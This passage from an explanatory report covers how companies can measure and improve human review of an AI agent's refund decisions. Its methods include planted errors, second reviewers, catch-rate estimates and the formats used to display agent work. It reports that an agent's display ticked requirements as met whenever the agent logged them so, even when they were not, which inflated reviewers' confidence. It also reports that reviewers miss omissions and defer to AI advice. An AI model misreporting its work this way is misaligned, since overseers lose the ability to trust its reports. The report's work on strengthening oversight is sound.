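A company can test reviewers by adding known errors to the outputs they check. BCG, a consulting firm, recommends doing this occasionally and telling reviewers when they miss an error. It also recommends comparing reviewers' rejection rate with the error rate found in testing. If tests suggest that 20% of outputs are wrong and reviewers reject only 5%, they may be catching about a quarter of the errors.

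Epping and colleagues tested a related method with 290 users of DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests. A third of the cell images had known answers, and users learned at once whether they had judged these correctly. The rest were unlabelled, and in every group 20% of them showed cancerous cells. When cancerous cells made up half of the known images instead of 20%, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms.

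For refunds, catching more errors is usually worth the extra false alarms. A second check of a false alarm costs $4 and an escaped error costs $200, so catching one more error saves enough to cover 50 false alarms. But using known cases for a third of the work would increase the cost of review by half. The experiment doesn't show whether a few planted errors a week would have a similar effect.

### A second independent reviewer

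If each of two reviewers catches 80% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 96%. If each catches 50%, together they catch 75%. Real reviewers tend to miss the same errors, so adding a second reviewer helps less than this.

When two reviewers check the same case, a company should investigate it if either one fails it. In the experiment with 10% cancerous cells, a majority vote of seven students missed more cancerous cells than a single student did, because most students missed the typical cancerous cell.

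Some errors can escape any number of reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and together they found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses legal drafting, argues that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work.

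Reviewing every refund a second time would cost more than it saves. When the first reviewer catches 80% of errors, 0.6% of cases still contain one, and a second review costs $4 but saves $0.96 on average. A second review makes more sense for large refunds, or for a small sample if the company wants to measure the first reviewer's catch rate.

To measure this, the company takes the errors one reviewer found and counts how many the other also found. In the earlier agreement test, the two refund reviewers each failed six of the same 200 cases, and two of those cases were failed by both. If all ten failed cases contained real errors, each reviewer found a third of the other's, which suggests a catch rate of 33% and about 18 errors in total (6 × 6 / 2). An adjudicator would first have to remove any false alarms, which would change both figures. If reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the method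 overstates the catch rate.

### Judging the case before seeing the agent's answer

A reviewer can read the customer's message, the policy and the records, and decide what refund is due before opening the agent's decision. The reviewer then has no suggestion to defer to while deciding, and can notice what the agent left out because they have redone part of the work.

Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which measures that made people think before accepting AI advice reduced overreliance. None of the experiments in the table above tested this approach, so its effect on the review of business documents is uncertain.

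An employee needs 15 minutes to settle a harder refund case from scratch, compared with 6 minutes to review one. To save time, the reviewer can write down only the amount due before seeing the agent's figure.

### Time limits and workload

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Repairing a defect also takes time, so this difference doesn't prove that spending longer helps reviewers catch more defects.

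Lijo directly controlled how much a reviewer could check, though the reviewer was an AI. It caught none of the wrong financial briefs with no look-ups in the source data, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine, which was enough to check every figure. People may choose their look-ups better or worse than the AI did, but they also can't compare a figure with a record they haven't opened.

BCG warns that managers with efficiency targets can push reviewers into cursory checks. If a refund company sets a target of 20 cases an hour, reviewers have 3 minutes per case, half the time a full review takes. The company would do better to specify which records a reviewer must open and staff for the time that takes.

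### Showing sources instead of the agent's account

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways to summarise an agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The ranking is tentative because the study had 12 participants and used different tasks for each format.

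The team then built a display that combined the list with links to the evidence and compared it with the agent's usual log, using 12 new participants. The participants found errors faster with the new display but caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each. Their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 with the log to 4.8 with the new display, on a seven-point scale. One possible reason is that the display put a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent had logged it as met, even if it wasn't.

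In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, written comments explaining the assertions didn't help overall either, and people were less accurate with poor comments than with good ones. A link to a source is useful if the reviewer opens it and compares it with the output.

### Correcting the observed error rate

Suppose the refund company plants 25 errors over several weeks and reviewers find 20, a catch rate of 80%. In the same period, the reviewers record 16 errors in 1,000 random cases, not counting the planted ones, and a second person confirms all 16. The observed error rate is 1.6%, and dividing that by the 80% catch rate gives an estimated true rate of 2%.

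With only 25 planted errors, the catch rate is uncertain. The table uses the Wilson interval described earlier and treats the 1.6% as exact.

| Planted errors found | 95% interval for the catch rate | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% | 1.7% to 3.3% |
| 20 of 25 | 61% to 91% | 1.8% to 2.6% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% | 1.8% to 2.2% |

The 1.6% is uncertain too, because it comes from only 16 errors. With 25 planted errors, the combined interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.4%. Planting 100 would barely narrow it, so a larger random sample would help more.

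The estimate can also be wrong if the planted errors are a different mix of types from the real ones. Suppose 15 of the 25 planted errors were wrong amounts, of which reviewers found 14, and 10 were overlooked earlier refunds, of which they found 6. If the 16 real errors they found were 6 wrong amounts and 10 overlooked refunds, the company should adjust the count for each type separately. That gives 6/0.93 + 10/0.6, or about 23 errors in 1,000 cases, which is an error rate of 2.3% instead of 2%.

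A harder problem is that planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors but only 50% of the real ones, the true error rate is 3.2%. The automated grader that Poeltl and colleagues tested missed a larger share of real violations than of planted ones. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), most AI systems also found more of the planted errors when the errors were more blatant. Both results come from automated systems, but the human experts in *EduPanel* also caught larger errors more often.

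The company can make planted errors more realistic by copying real ones from customer complaints, payment disputes and earlier reviews. But somebody eventually noticed all of those errors. Complaints, for example, will include few overpayments, because customers are probably less likely to report receiving too much than too little. The measured catch rate is therefore probably too high, and the corrected error rate of 2% too low.
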